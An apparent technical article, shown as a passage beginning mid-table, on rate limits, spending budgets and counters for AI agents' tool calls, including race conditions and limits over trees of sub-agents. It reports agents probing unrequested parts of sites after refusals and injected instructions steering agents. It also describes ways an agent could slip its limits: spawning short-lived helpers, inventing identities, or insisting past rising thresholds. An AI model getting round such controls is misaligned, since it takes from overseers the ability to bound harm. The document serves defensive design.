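| 62 hours (Friday 6 pm to Monday 8 am) | 18,600 | 2,480 | 360 | 360 |

The smallest bound is sometimes higher than the number the agent could actually send. For a delay of 61 minutes, the smallest bound is 80, from the hourly limit, but the agent could send only 45, with 40 in the first eight minutes and five more when the hour is over.

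Adding a limit over a longer window gives more protection only if that limit is lower than the total the shorter window already allows. An agent limited to 5 emails a minute can send 300 an hour, so an hourly limit of 300 would change nothing.

The limiter can use a single log of the past day's calls for all three windows. Here that log holds at most 120 timestamps, or 960 bytes. For each new call, the limiter counts the timestamps from the last minute, the last hour and the whole day, and refuses the call if any count has reached its limit. The agent then has to wait until all three counts are below their limits.

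### Separate limits and weights

A single limit for all tools is usually too loose for some and too tight for others. An agent that investigates a network fault may need hundreds of queries but only one or two configuration changes. A limit of 300 calls an hour would allow 300 changes, while a limit of 3 would stop the investigation almost at once. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes each level of an agent's authority by its read tools, its write tools and the checks the agent cannot bypass. It also separates drafting a change from applying it. An operator could set a separate limit for each kind of action, such as 300 reads, 20 drafts and 3 applied changes an hour.

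Reads still need a limit, because an agent that reads customer records may be leaking them and because some reads use a lot of resources. Zuplo recommends a tighter limit for a request that makes a language model write a report than for one that checks whether a server is running.

A limiter can also give each call a weight *w* and let it run only if the total weight over the last *W* seconds, including the new call, is at most *H*. The total weight in time *D* is then at most *H* × ⌈*D*/*W*⌉, so the operator no longer has to multiply the number of calls by the largest effect one call could have. The natural weight for a payment is its amount, and an email can be weighted by its number of recipients. If the email limit is 100 recipients an hour, an email to 500 people can never pass, so the software should send it to a person for approval.

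The limiter must calculate the weight from the call's arguments before the call runs. This is easy for a payment tool but much harder for a tool that runs any command the agent writes, since a short command may delete one file or all of them. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their own system can check less when a tool accepts free-form commands.

Separate totals for emails, money and configuration changes avoid two problems with a single risk score. With a single score, an operator would have to decide how many emails are as bad as a $100 payment, and the agent could use the whole allowance on whichever action the operator had rated too low. Du and colleagues also track each quantity separately.

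### Why the check has to come before the call

Each call adds one to a limiter's count of calls, so the increase is known in advance, but how much money a call costs is usually known only when it has finished. Khan, whose catalogue of overruns appeared earlier, tested how much difference this makes.

The test reproduced a retry loop from the catalogue under a cap of $0.0054. Khan ran it with five existing mechanisms. Three were the step limits of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are frameworks for building agents. The fourth was a spending check added to LangGraph, and the fifth was the budget feature of LiteLLM, a gateway between programs and model providers. Khan compared these with his own library, which estimates the cost of each call beforehand and refuses the call if the estimate doesn't fit under the cap. He ran each combination of mechanism and model ten times. The table gives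 average spending as a percentage of the cap.

| Mechanism | What it checks | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, limit of 20 | Steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, limit of 5 | Steps | 80% | 1,395% | No run finished |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 | Turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| LangGraph with spending check | Cost, after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
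| LiteLLM | Cost, after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's library | Estimated cost, before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The step limits restricted the number of steps but not spending, because the price of a step varies. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CrewAI's runs cost about 7.5 cents on average, nearly 14 times the cap. Khan included these limits because operators in the catalogue had relied on them to control spending. CrewAI has no result with Llama because the model kept producing badly formed tool calls, and CrewAI's internal retries ran out before its step limit took effect. A counter inside the agent's loop misses attempts that never reach it, so the limiter should count calls at the point where they leave.

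The spending checks came much closer but still let the agent exceed the cap. Suppose the budget is $10, the agent has spent $9.50 and the next call will cost $3. A check made after each call allows the $3 call because $9.50 is below $10. The total reaches $12.50, and the check blocks the call after that. If the agent makes one call at a time, the overshoot is always less than the cost of one call, so it is serious only when calls are expensive.

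To prevent this, the limiter has to reserve an amount *r* before the call that is at least as large as the call could cost, and refuse the call if the amount already counted plus *r* exceeds the budget. Afterwards it replaces *r* with the actual cost. The budget then holds as long as *r* is never too low. A simpler version of Khan's method, which estimated less carefully, spent 168% of the budget with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 153% with Llama. Khan's guarantee excludes models that produce hidden reasoning text that the provider bills for but the caller's output limit does not cover.

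Overestimating costs can make a limit refuse tasks before the budget is spent. In a trial with a $0.05 cap, Khan's library allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, although the agent had spent only $0.0404. The amounts reserved had averaged more than five times the actual cost. More exact estimates came to about the true cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

The table's 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 makes the library look better than it was, because the library refused every call and the agent did no work. A test with Claude Sonnet 4 and a larger cap of $0.02 is more informative. All five other mechanisms exceeded the cap in every one of 30 runs, and the library never did. Khan had set the models to give nearly identical output each time, so the 30 runs are closer to one observation than to 30. However, the explanation doesn't depend on the number of runs, and in tests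 with a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same estimates also stayed within the cap. An operator can therefore get this benefit without Khan's library if the operator's own check runs before each call and uses high enough estimates.

### Setting a limit from normal behaviour

The harm bound sets a ceiling for *N*. If the operator can tolerate total harm of *H*, then *N* should be at most *H* / (*h* × ⌈*D*/*W*⌉). *N* should also be high enough for the agent's normal work, since a lower limit would keep interrupting useful tasks.

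Suppose the operator can tolerate 40 bad emails and reacts within half an hour. An hourly limit can be at most 40. If the agent sent 25 emails in its busiest normal hour, any limit from 25 to 40 works. If it sent 60, no hourly limit can both allow that hour and keep bad emails to 40, so the operator has to change something else. For example, it could keep a limit of 5 a minute and ensure that an alarm stops the agent within eight minutes. That also allows at most 40 bad emails, but leaves enough capacity for the busy hour.

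Harmful use can exceed normal use by so much that the exact size of the cap hardly matters. Zuplo also retells how a startup in Mexico normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models until someone stole its access key and ran up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours. This was theft rather than an agent's mistake, but a monthly cap of $1,800, ten times normal spending, would have stopped it after a little over an hour at the average rate.

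Du and colleagues, who work at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University, provide a more systematic method. Their system, RATION, sets thresholds from records of earlier tasks:

1. A language model sorts past requests into categories, such as booking a trip or processing a refund.
2. For each past task that ran without an attack, the system records the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact an outside party, and the number of model tokens.
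3. In each category, the threshold for each quantity is the 95th percentile of the recorded values. With 40 past tasks, this is the 38th value in ascending order. With fewer than 20, it is the highest value.
4. When a new request arrives, a language model picks its category and so its thresholds. A request that fits no category gets the highest thresholds of all.

These are counts per task, so in the terms used here they are budgets, not rate limits. The same method can set a rate limit if the operator records calls per hour instead. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, about one normal hour in 20 exceeds it. For an agent that works eight hours a day, that means an interruption about every two and a half days, compared with every twelve and a half days at the 99th percentile. The operator also has to remove any runaway loops from the records, because they would raise the threshold for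 every later task.

RATION holds a call that exceeds one of these thresholds instead of refusing it, and prompts the agent to reread the user's request and decide whether the action is necessary. If so, the agent may propose the call again. Each interruption raises the threshold to 1.5 times its previous value.

The system also has fixed rules. Some come from the user's request, such as a named recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a total of three emails. Another rule restricts the agent to tools that earlier tasks in the same category used. RATION blocks any call that breaks a fixed rule.

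### What the thresholds achieved

Du and colleagues tested the whole system on four collections of simulated tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. They set the thresholds using four fifths of the requests and tested them on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had tested the thresholds on every request.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without and with RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
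|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

These are strong results, and the agent lost little useful work. On DTap, a rival defence restricted the agent to a preselected set of tools. Only 11.2% of attacks succeeded against it, but the agent completed 27.3% of its tasks under attack.

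Most of the improvement, however, came from the fixed rules. Du and colleagues switched on the parts of the system one after another, with the calibrated thresholds last. On AgentDyn, the thresholds cut successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4%. They also cut task completion from 63.6% to 57.3% under attack and from 70.0% to 63.3% without an attack. The last figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. In DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds left successful attacks unchanged at 6.4% and slightly increased task completion.

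Because the thresholds came last, they could only be credited with stopping attacks that everything else had missed, so the test may understate how well they would work alone. Still, the totals taken from the user's request seem to have been more useful. Adding them to the rules on individual calls reduced successful attacks from 22.4% to 9.1% on AgentDyn and from 17.2% to 14.7% in the telecom tasks. If a user asks for three emails, a limit of three is better than one based on past behaviour.

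Du and colleagues tried thresholds at the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile and the highest recorded value, and the attack success rate changed by less than half a percentage point in both sets of tasks. This is somewhat reassuring for an operator with incomplete records, though the change may also have been small because few attacks were left for the thresholds to stop.

A smaller test, with no attacker, is closer to the accidents that rate limits usually address. Du and colleagues gave agents web tasks in which the requested page was missing or the website refused requests because of its own rate limit. Without a defence, the agents did something unsafe in 83.3% of the 12 missing-page tasks, mostly by probing parts of the site that the user hadn't asked about, and in 11.1% of the 18 rate-limit tasks. With RATION, neither group had an unsafe run. The test is small and doesn't separate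 the effect of the thresholds from that of the fixed rules. It suggests that an agent may respond to a refusal by trying to get access another way, so an operator should check what its own agent does after a refusal.

### What rising thresholds do to the bound

The harm bound assumes that *N* is fixed, but RATION's calibrated thresholds rise with each interruption. A first threshold of *T* becomes *T* × 1.5^*k* after *k* interruptions, and Du and colleagues set no maximum for *k*. A threshold of 20 calls rises to 30, then 45, then about 68, and is above 1,150 after ten interruptions. An agent that insists each time that its action is necessary can therefore make 1,000 calls after only ten reminders.

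The interruptions also become rarer as the agent's behaviour becomes more unusual. The first comes after 20 calls and the second 10 calls later, but the tenth and last comes more than 250 calls after the ninth. The model itself decides whether to continue, even though an attacker may have misled it or it may be stuck in a loop. The thresholds prompt the model to reconsider, which evidently helps in some cases, but they don't limit the total number of calls.

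That may be a reasonable choice for the benchmarks, where no person is available and a hard stop would make every unusually long task fail. In real use, Du and colleagues expect the system to ask the user what to do when a call violates the policy. An operator could also limit the number of increases. If the limit starts at 20 and can increase twice, it reaches a maximum of 45, and an agent that hits that maximum stops until someone has looked at it.

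A safer arrangement adds a fixed limit above the rising threshold and sets it from the harm bound. Suppose past behaviour suggests a threshold of 20 emails an hour and the operator can tolerate 40. The limiter holds the twenty-first email and prompts the agent to reconsider. The threshold then rises to 30, and the limiter does the same at the thirty-first. The threshold would next rise to 45, but the limiter refuses the forty-first email, whatever reason the agent gives, because it exceeds the fixed limit of 40.

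## Keeping the count correct when calls run in parallel

A limit of 40 emails stops the forty-first only if the limiter's count is correct when it checks the call. Keeping the count correct is easy when one agent makes one call at a time. But a model can propose several calls in one turn, and an agent can start sub-agents that run in parallel, so the limiter can allow two calls when only one permit remains.

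### The race

Suppose the limit is 10 emails an hour, nine have gone out, and two sub-agents share the count.

1. Sub-agent A asks to send an email. The limiter reads the count, which is 9.
2. Sub-agent B asks to send an email. The limiter reads the count, which is still 9.
3. For A, the limiter finds that 9 is below 10 and allows the email.
4. For B, it finds the same and allows that email too.
5. A's email leaves, and the limiter raises the count to 10.
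6. B's email leaves, and the limiter raises the count to 11.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order of the steps. If step 5 had come before step 2, the limiter would have refused B.

The count itself can also end up wrong. If the limiter reads a count of 9 for each of two emails, adds 1 and stores the result, it writes 10 twice and the eleventh email is never counted. LiteLLM's gateway had a fault of this kind when several copies of it shared a count. Each copy used to set the shared value but now adds to it instead, according to Dholakia and Jaffer's release notes, *v1.68.0-stable*.

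When only one call remains under a limit of *N*, a limiter that checks *k* calls before recording any of them can let all *k* through, bringing the total to *N* − 1 + *k*. The size of *k* depends mostly on the time between the check and the recording. This gap is perhaps a fraction of a millisecond if the limiter records the call straight after the check, but if it records the call only when it finishes, the gap lasts as long as the call, which can be many seconds for a call to a model.

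Token limits often have a longer gap between checking the count and updating it, because the provider doesn't report how many tokens a call used until it responds. Microsoft warns in its documentation for the Azure gateway's token limit that requests made at nearly the same time can temporarily exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 5,000 tokens a minute, the count is 4,900, and five calls of 2,000 tokens each arrive together. All five can run, bringing the total to 14,900, and the gateway blocks only later calls.

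### Locks and atomic operations

A lock is a marker that only one piece of code can hold at a time. The limiter takes the lock, reads the count, adds one if it is below the limit, and releases the lock. B's check has to wait until A's has finished, and by then the count is 10.

The delay depends on what the developer puts inside the lock. Checking and increasing a number in memory takes very little time. But if the limiter holds the lock until the email is sent, the calls run one after another, and three two-second calls take six seconds. An ordinary lock also works only within one program, so it doesn't control a second copy of the limiter on another machine.

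Python agents that run their calls as asyncio tasks in a single thread need no lock for a simple count, as long as the code doesn't wait for anything between checking the count and incrementing it. The asyncio library switches between tasks only where the code waits, so no other task can run between those two steps. The race appears when a developer puts the call itself, which involves a long wait, between them.

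An atomic check-and-increment does both steps inside the store that holds the count. Redis, for example, can run a short script from start to finish without running any other command in between. This keeps the count correct even when the calls come from different machines, but each check requires a trip over the network.

A simpler version adds one to the count first and then checks the result. A gets back 10 and may proceed, while B gets back 11 and is refused. If refused calls shouldn't count, the limiter then subtracts the one it added for B.

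### Reservations

A lock or an atomic increment is enough for counting calls. Limits on money and model tokens also need a reservation, as in Khan's library. When calls overlap, the limiter has to count the reservations of all the calls still running.

Let *B* be the budget, *U* the amount already charged for finished calls, *R* the total reserved for calls still running, and *r* the most that the new call could use. The limiter allows the call if

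*U* + *R* + *r* ≤ *B*

and adds *r* to *R* in the same indivisible step. When the call finishes, the limiter subtracts *r* from *R* and adds the actual cost to *U*. This last step is called settlement. If no call costs more than its reservation, settlement can never raise *U* + *R*, so the budget holds however many calls run at once. Leaving out *R* would bring the race back, because every call would then compare itself only with finished calls.

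The drawback of this method is that some of the allowance sits unused while calls run. Khan's default estimates often reserved several times the actual cost, although an adaptive version lowered the median from 2.5 to 2.1 times without slowing the calls. If $1 is left and each call costs 10 cents but reserves 60, only one call can run at a time, although the money would cover ten.

In this case, the limiter should make the second call wait instead of refusing it. Once the first call settles at 10 cents, 90 cents are available and the second call can start. A refusal makes sense only when the call wouldn't fit even if every running call cost nothing.

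*Agent libOS* distinguishes a preflight check, which sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which sets aside the most a call could use. Suppose 6,000 tokens are left and two calls could each use up to 4,000. Preflight would let both through because each fits on its own, though it can still reject a 7,000-token call early. A reservation records the first call's 4,000 tokens in persistent storage before the call is sent, so only 2,000 remain and the second call doesn't fit.

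What happens to the 4,000 depends on how the first call ends:

- If it finishes and used 1,500 tokens, the system charges 1,500 and frees the other 2,500.
- If the system can establish that the call never started, it frees all 4,000.
- If the call may have run and there is no better measurement, the system charges all 4,000.

The third rule in effect counts an email whose confirmation never arrived. *Agent libOS* does not accept a timeout or a missing reply as evidence that nothing happened. This protects the limit, but ten timeouts would use up the hour's allowance even if no email arrived. The permits come back after an hour under a rate limit, but with a budget someone has to find out what happened and correct the total.

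Settlement can fail after the email has been sent, and the email can't be recalled. *Agent libOS* therefore keeps the unsettled reservation on record, where it can also be resolved after a crash. Its count of model calls can treat several attempts to reach the provider as one call, so according to the paper, the counters don't give the exact number of requests or the provider's bill.

Slow calls can also push an agent over its rate limit. Suppose a sliding log allows ten emails a minute, and ten calls start at second 0 but hang until second 61. Their timestamps expire at second 60, so ten more calls can start at second 61, and all 20 emails go out together. The limiter can prevent this by counting each call from its start until a full minute after it ends. This delays the return of the agent's allowance by the length of the call.

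### A separate share for each sub-agent

The parent can also divide its allowance beforehand, so that its sub-agents don't share a counter. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets out rules for this. The shares may not add up to more than the parent's allowance. The parent usually holds back 10–15% for coordination and unexpected needs. It can divide the rest equally, by the estimated difficulty of each task, or according to what the sub-agents ask for, up to a cap. A sub-agent that finishes returns what it didn't use to a common pool.

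A limit of 10 emails an hour could be split among three sub-agents by giving each one three and holding one back. No sub-agent then has to wait for another's check. But if one has six customers to write to and the others have none, it stops after three emails and seven of the ten go unused. A sub-agent that makes several calls at once still needs a lock or an atomic operation on its own counter.

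Returning unused allowance takes more care with a rate limit than with a budget. If a sub-agent finishes after sending two of its three permitted emails, it can return only one permit immediately. Each of the other two becomes available an hour after its email was sent, so the limiter has to keep those timestamps after the sub-agent has gone.

Ye and Tan tested the rules on 50 research tasks, with at most 100,000 tokens to share among three agents. The shares never added up to more than the total, but in one task an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor checked usage only after each action. If each agent must stay within its share, the system also needs to reserve tokens before each action. The three agents worked in sequence, each using the previous one's results, so the test provides little evidence about parallel calls.

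### The forgetful operator

Khan tested what happens when a developer forgets the lock. In each run, three sub-agents each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time, under a shared cap of 60 thousandths of a cent. Each call was estimated at 31 thousandths but cost 23. At the actual cost, two calls would fit under the cap and three would exceed it at 69.

The unlocked version checked the cap before the call and recorded the cost afterwards. Khan compared it with a Python version that used a lock and reservations, a similar one in Rust, and a Rust version that split the budget into three shares, which he ran with two caps. The table gives amounts in thousandths of a cent.

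| Version | Cap | Calls that ran, of 3 | Average spending | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, separate shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, separate shares | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

Khan's abstract counts three disciplined versions, which fits if the two caps for the split version count as one.

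The unlocked version failed every time because all three sub-agents checked the cap before any of them had recorded a cost. The Python lock prevented this, but it let only one call run because two reservations of 31 come to 62, which is over the cap. A second call could have run, for a total of 46, if the refused sub-agents had waited for the first to settle. Splitting the same cap into shares of 20 let no calls run, because each share was below the estimate of 31.

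The other zeros in the last column are less informative than they look. With the cap at 100, three calls costing a total of 69 would have fitted without a lock. The Rust version with a lock used a shorter prompt that cost 1 per call, so even three calls at once couldn't have reached 60. That run does show that the lock and reservation worked, since only one of the three calls got through. Khan acknowledges the difference in prompts but has not repeated the run with the original prompt. Only the Python version with a lock both prevented a real overrun and let the agent do some work.

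The 30 runs were nearly identical, as in Khan's comparison of spending caps, so they show how the race works but not how often it happens. Khan wrote the unlocked code for the experiment and modelled it on the delegation failures in his catalogue.

Khan claims a modest advantage for the Rust library, which is that Rust's compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it again after passing it on. The four-line Python counter matched the library for a single agent, and a correct lock matched it for several. Khan translated the unlocked pattern into Rust in three ways, and none of them compiled, so a developer who forgets the lock finds out before the program runs. This helps few operators at present because none of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust. The protection also doesn't extend beyond one running program.

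Everyone else has to find a missing lock by testing, with a cap low enough to reveal the problem. In Khan's tests, the unlocked version exceeded caps of 50 and 60 but stayed within caps of 69 and 100. A developer who tested only the higher caps would have concluded that it worked. A useful test starts more calls at once than the limit allows and makes each call slow enough for the checks to overlap.

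### Several machines

Companies often run several copies of a gateway and spread calls among them. If each copy keeps its own count, three copies with a limit of 10 emails can let 30 through. API7's gateway documentation, *AI Rate Limiting*, says that by default the effective limit is roughly the configured limit times the number of copies. Microsoft's token limit also counts separately at each gateway.

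A central count avoids this because every copy checks the same store with an atomic operation, so the limit holds across all of them. Kong says this typically adds a few milliseconds per request, compared with tens of microseconds for Kong's own processing. Jaffer (2026), LiteLLM's chief technology officer, also reports single-digit milliseconds when Redis is healthy. He warns that a struggling store can delay each operation for 20 to 30 seconds before it times out, so the limiter needs its own, much shorter timeout.

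A central count is usually the better choice for agents, because the few milliseconds it adds hardly matter when an agent waits seconds for each answer from a model, though they do matter to a gateway that handles thousands of web requests a second. LiteLLM has moved toward a central count. Its *v1.72.2-stable* release notes describe a limiter that queries Redis as part of each check and uses scripts to make the checks atomic. The company claims that no requests exceed the limit, but the notes give no measurements.

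The operator also has to make sure there is only one count. Kong's *Rate Limiting Advanced plugin allowing for limits much larger than specified* describes a limit of 10 that let 15 to 20 requests through. The operator had entered the address of a Redis cluster in the wrong setting, and the gateway split the count between several keys. Clocks can cause a smaller error. A machine whose clock is two seconds fast may drop old calls from a sliding log two seconds early. Taking the time from the store's clock avoids this.

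Many gateways instead count locally and merge their counts every few seconds. This avoids a request to the store on each call, but each machine's count omits the calls the others have allowed since the last merge. Suppose three machines share a limit of 100 calls a minute and merge every five seconds. If the total is 94 at one merge and each machine then receives ten calls before the next, each will allow six. The total reaches 94 + 18 = 112.

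The largest excess follows from the same reasoning. Let *m* be the number of machines, *q* the calls that each receives per second, and *s* the seconds between merges. The worst case comes when exactly *qs* calls remain at a merge. Each of the *m* machines then allows *qs* calls, although there was room for only one lot, so the excess is

(*m* − 1) × *q* × *s*

In the example, that is 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 calls. If each machine receives at least *N* calls between merges, a burst at the start of a new window can bring the total to *m* × *N*.

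API7's *Improve Rate Limiting Accuracy Across Gateway Instances* gives the same formula and tests it. Two machines each received 400 requests a second and merged their counts every 0.2 seconds, for an expected excess of 80 requests. With a limit of 500 a second they allowed about 579, and with a limit of 1,000 per ten seconds they allowed 1,085 to 1,087. Fixed windows repeated this excess in every window. A sliding counter started 8.2% over the ten-second limit, then compensated by allowing fewer requests, and finished the test 0.2% over in total. That works well for protecting a server but helps less with an agent, because sending fewer emails in the next minute doesn't take back the extra ones already sent.

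Merging more often reduces the excess, but perhaps by less than the formula predicts. Dholakia and Jaffer report that merging every 0.01 seconds and adding to the count instead of setting it cut LiteLLM's largest excess from 189 requests to 10. The test used three machines and 100 requests a second. Even if each machine received 100, the formula predicts an excess of only 2. One likely reason is that a merge takes time, so the counts are older than the merge interval. Kong's *Rate Limiting Advanced plugin showing WARN in logs* says its gateway can merge every 0.02 seconds but advises against intervals below one second because of the extra load.

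Agents are a hard case for delayed merging because their limits are often small and their calls come in bursts. If sub-agents attempt 30 emails within a second and the load balancer spreads them evenly over three machines, all 30 can pass a limit of 10 before the first merge. An operator who uses delayed merging across *m* machines should therefore calculate the harm bound with *m* × *N* instead of the limit *N*.

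The system can keep the bound at *N* without consulting the store on every call. The operator can give each machine a fixed share, such as three of the ten emails, but then an agent whose calls all reach one machine can send only three. For a budget, a machine can take a batch of permits from the central count in one atomic operation and hand them out locally. The total never exceeds the budget, although permits may go unused on a machine that receives few calls.

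The load balancer can also send all calls under one counter key to the same machine, where a local counter with a lock is exact. It has to choose the machine by the counter key, not the calling agent's ID. Otherwise, three sub-agents that should share a limit of ten emails may reach three different machines and get ten each.

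## Whose calls are counted together

Suppose an operator allows an agent 20 emails an hour and runs it in five sessions at once. A limiter that counts by agent allows up to 20 emails an hour in total, while one that counts by session allows up to 100. The counter key, here the agent or the session, also determines which sessions have to wait when the allowance runs out.

### The possible keys

| Counter key | Calls that share a count | What can go wrong |
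|---|---|---|
| Process | All calls from one running copy of the program | Every extra copy brings its own allowance |
| Session | Calls in one conversation or connection | Every new session starts with a fresh allowance |
| Task | Calls made for one job | An agent with many small tasks gets an allowance for each |
| Agent | All calls by one agent, in any session | Its sub-agents bring allowances of their own |
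| Tool | All calls to one tool | Two tools with the same effect have separate allowances |
| Credential, such as an API key | All calls made with it | A user with three keys gets three allowances, while agents that share a key block each other |
| User | All calls on one person's behalf | One runaway agent blocks the person's other agents |
| Organisation | All calls by a company's users and agents | One user can block the whole company |

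Narrow keys, such as the process or session, tend to let too many calls through. Broad keys, such as the user or organisation, limit the total, but they also block agents that have done nothing wrong and make it hard to tell which agent used up the allowance.

### When several agents share one count

Sentry records errors in other companies' software, and agents can query those records through its MCP server. The server allows each user 60 requests per 60 seconds, according to *Never Ship an MCP Server Without a Rate Limit* (nate, 2026), a post on Zuplo's blog. A user reported on GitHub that three or four parallel automation runs used up this allowance within seconds because they all counted as one user. Four runs making two requests a second each would use it up in 7.5 seconds, and all four could then be blocked for most of a minute.

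Zeke's *My MCP Server Got Rate-Limited After Auth. Here's the 5-Line Fix* describes the same report but places the limit in Sentry's general API, behind the MCP server. According to Sentry's *Rate Limits*, each endpoint of that API (each type of request) has its own maximum. This doesn't fit a single allowance of 60 very well, so nate's version seems more likely. Both posts promote products that slow agents down, but in either version several ordinary runs drew on an allowance too small for all of them.

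A faulty agent makes this much worse. Suppose three healthy agents each try one call every ten seconds, while a fourth is stuck in a loop and tries ten calls a second. With a fixed window of 60 calls a minute, the four agents use up the allowance about six seconds into each minute. The faulty agent gets nearly all of those calls because it tries most often. The healthy agents get about two of the 18 calls they need, and the limiter refuses the other 16.

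The total also doesn't show who is responsible. nate quotes a report about a user of GitHub's MCP server who kept hitting GitHub's limit of 5,000 requests an hour. The user's count rose from 2,995 to 4,192 within seconds. Someone had to work through the problem with the user to find the cause, which was an extension in the user's code editor.

An operator can avoid both problems by recording which agent made each call and adding a lower limit for each agent under the shared one. With 60 calls a minute for the user and 20 for each agent, the looping agent stops at 20. That leaves 40 for the three healthy agents, which need only 18.

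### Counting under more than one key

Many services already combine keys. Buildkite's *Remote MCP server rate limits* gives each user of its software-building service 50 requests a minute, separate from their organisation's quota for other requests. Buildkite did this so that one person could not use up the whole organisation's quota. But the total now grows with the number of users, and each user's agents still compete for the same 50 requests.

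Senso's *What is the rate limit?* sets a limit of 60 requests a minute for each API key, counted across all of a customer's processes. If Senso counted by process instead, a customer running ten copies of an agent would get 600 a minute. A limit on each key still leaves open whether a customer with several keys gets several allowances. Vaam's *Rate limits* counts by user account, so all of a user's connections and API keys share 60 calls a minute for reading and 10 for tools that change data. Vaam also caps each network address at 120 requests a minute, so two colleagues who share an address and read at full speed use up the limit for everyone else on it.

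Separate limits for each tool need a combined limit as well. Splunk's *Beta feature* describes an administrator allowing one tool 1,000 requests a minute and another 100, with a global limit on the sum of all tool calls. If an agent can send email through both a mail tool and a customer-records tool, two limits of 20 an hour allow 40 emails an hour. Counting all emails together, whichever tool sends them, keeps the total at 20.

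Honeycomb, a monitoring service, counts each user's calls to each tool separately. Most of its tools allow 50 calls a minute per user, and one allows only 10. Its agent sessions may expire after 24 hours, and the user then has to start a new chat. Because Honeycomb counts by user, the new chat doesn't give the user a new allowance.

A key can also include a part that the operator didn't choose. Cloudflare's limiter for programs that run on its network keeps a separate count at each Cloudflare location. The key is therefore, in effect, the user plus the location, and an agent whose requests reach two locations has two allowances. A limit may also be off until an operator turns it on. marianfoo's *rate limiting*, the documentation of an open-source server for SAP business systems, describes a per-address limit, a per-user limit that is off by default, and a shared cap on simultaneous calls.

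### Limits over a tree of agents

If *m* agents may each make *N* calls in a window, they can make *mN* in total. Suppose an agent with a limit of 10 emails an hour starts four sub-agents, each with the same limit. The five agents can send 50 emails an hour. If each sub-agent starts four more, there are 21 agents, which can send 210 emails an hour although none exceeds its own limit.

*Agent libOS* avoids this by counting each use of a resource against the process that made it and all of that process's ancestors. It does this for budgets, but the same rule works for a rate limit if the limiter keeps a sliding log for every agent and records each email's timestamp in the logs of the sender and all its ancestors.

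With the limits left at 10, the whole tree can now send only 10 emails an hour, because every email also counts against the parent. But one sub-agent could use all 10. Suppose the operator therefore lowers the limit for each sub-agent, here called A to D, to 4:

| Event | Sub-agent's count (limit 4) | Parent's count (limit 10) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends 4 emails | 4 | 4 | All go out |
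| A tries a fifth | 4 | 4 | Refused, because A is at its limit |
| B sends 3 | 3 | 7 | All go out |
| C sends 2 | 2 | 9 | Both go out |
| The parent sends 1 | Not applicable | 10 | It goes out |
| D tries its first | 0 | 10 | Refused, because the parent is at its limit |

A's loop used only four emails from the shared limit, but D could not send any. A sub-agent is guaranteed only the emails left over when everyone else has used their full limits. Here the other three sub-agents can send 12 between them, more than the parent's limit of 10, so D is guaranteed none. If each sub-agent had a limit of 2 and the parent could send 2 itself, all five would be guaranteed their share. This is Ye and Tan's fixed division, which risks leaving emails unused. An operator has to choose between guaranteed and flexible shares, but the total stays at 10 either way.

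The limiter must check and update every log from the sender to the top of the tree in one indivisible step. If any log has reached its limit, the limiter records nothing in the others.

Counting a sub-agent's calls against its parent's limit also prevents the parent from using short-lived sub-agents to get around the limit. With independent limits, a parent could run ten helpers in an hour, one after another, each sending 10 emails. The helpers alone would send 100 emails, although only two agents ever existed at once. If the parent's log also records those emails, the entries remain after a helper is gone, so replacing it doesn't allow more emails.

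A cap on simultaneous agents would not have prevented this. If at most *m* agents exist at once and at most *c* start in any window, at most *m* + *c* agents can be active in that window. If each has its own limit of *N* calls, together they can make up to (*m* + *c*) × *N* calls. An operator therefore needs to limit both how many agents run at once and how many start in a window. Limiting starts helps even when the parent's count limits the emails, because each new agent makes paid model calls before it sends anything.

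Copies of an agent need the same treatment as new sub-agents. *Agent libOS* can save an agent's state and later start a copy from it. The copy gets a new identity, and the system reserves its saved budget from the current parent's budget. Otherwise, someone could save an agent that still had its full budget and start ten copies to get ten times the budget.

The tree covers only agents that the software has recorded as related. An agent can start another by scheduling a job for tomorrow or sending a message, and the new agent may then be placed at the top of a separate tree. The software should record which agent started the new one and count the new agent's calls against that agent's limit too. A limit for the whole organisation helps when the software fails to record the link.

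### Who assigns the identity

All of these counts depend on the limiter knowing which agent is calling. Microsoft's sliding log, for example, creates an empty list for any agent identifier it has not seen before. That is correct for a new agent, but an agent that could invent identifiers would never reach its limit. A per-agent limit therefore needs the following:

- The runtime, which is the software that starts and runs the agents, assigns each identity and records the agent's parent.
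- The limiter takes the identity from the runtime or from a verified login, and ignores any identity written in the call itself.
- The agent cannot change its identity or obtain a second one.
- Starting an agent counts against a limit.
- The identity stays the same after a restart.

The source of a caller's identity is easy to overlook, as sample code in Cloudflare's documentation shows. Cloudflare recommends counting by user instead of by network address, which is good advice because many people can share an address. But the sample reads the user's identifier from the request's URL, which the caller writes. If the identifier is missing, the code uses an empty key, so all callers without one share a count. The sample is probably short to keep it readable. In a working system, the developer should take the identifier from the verified login and refuse calls that have none.

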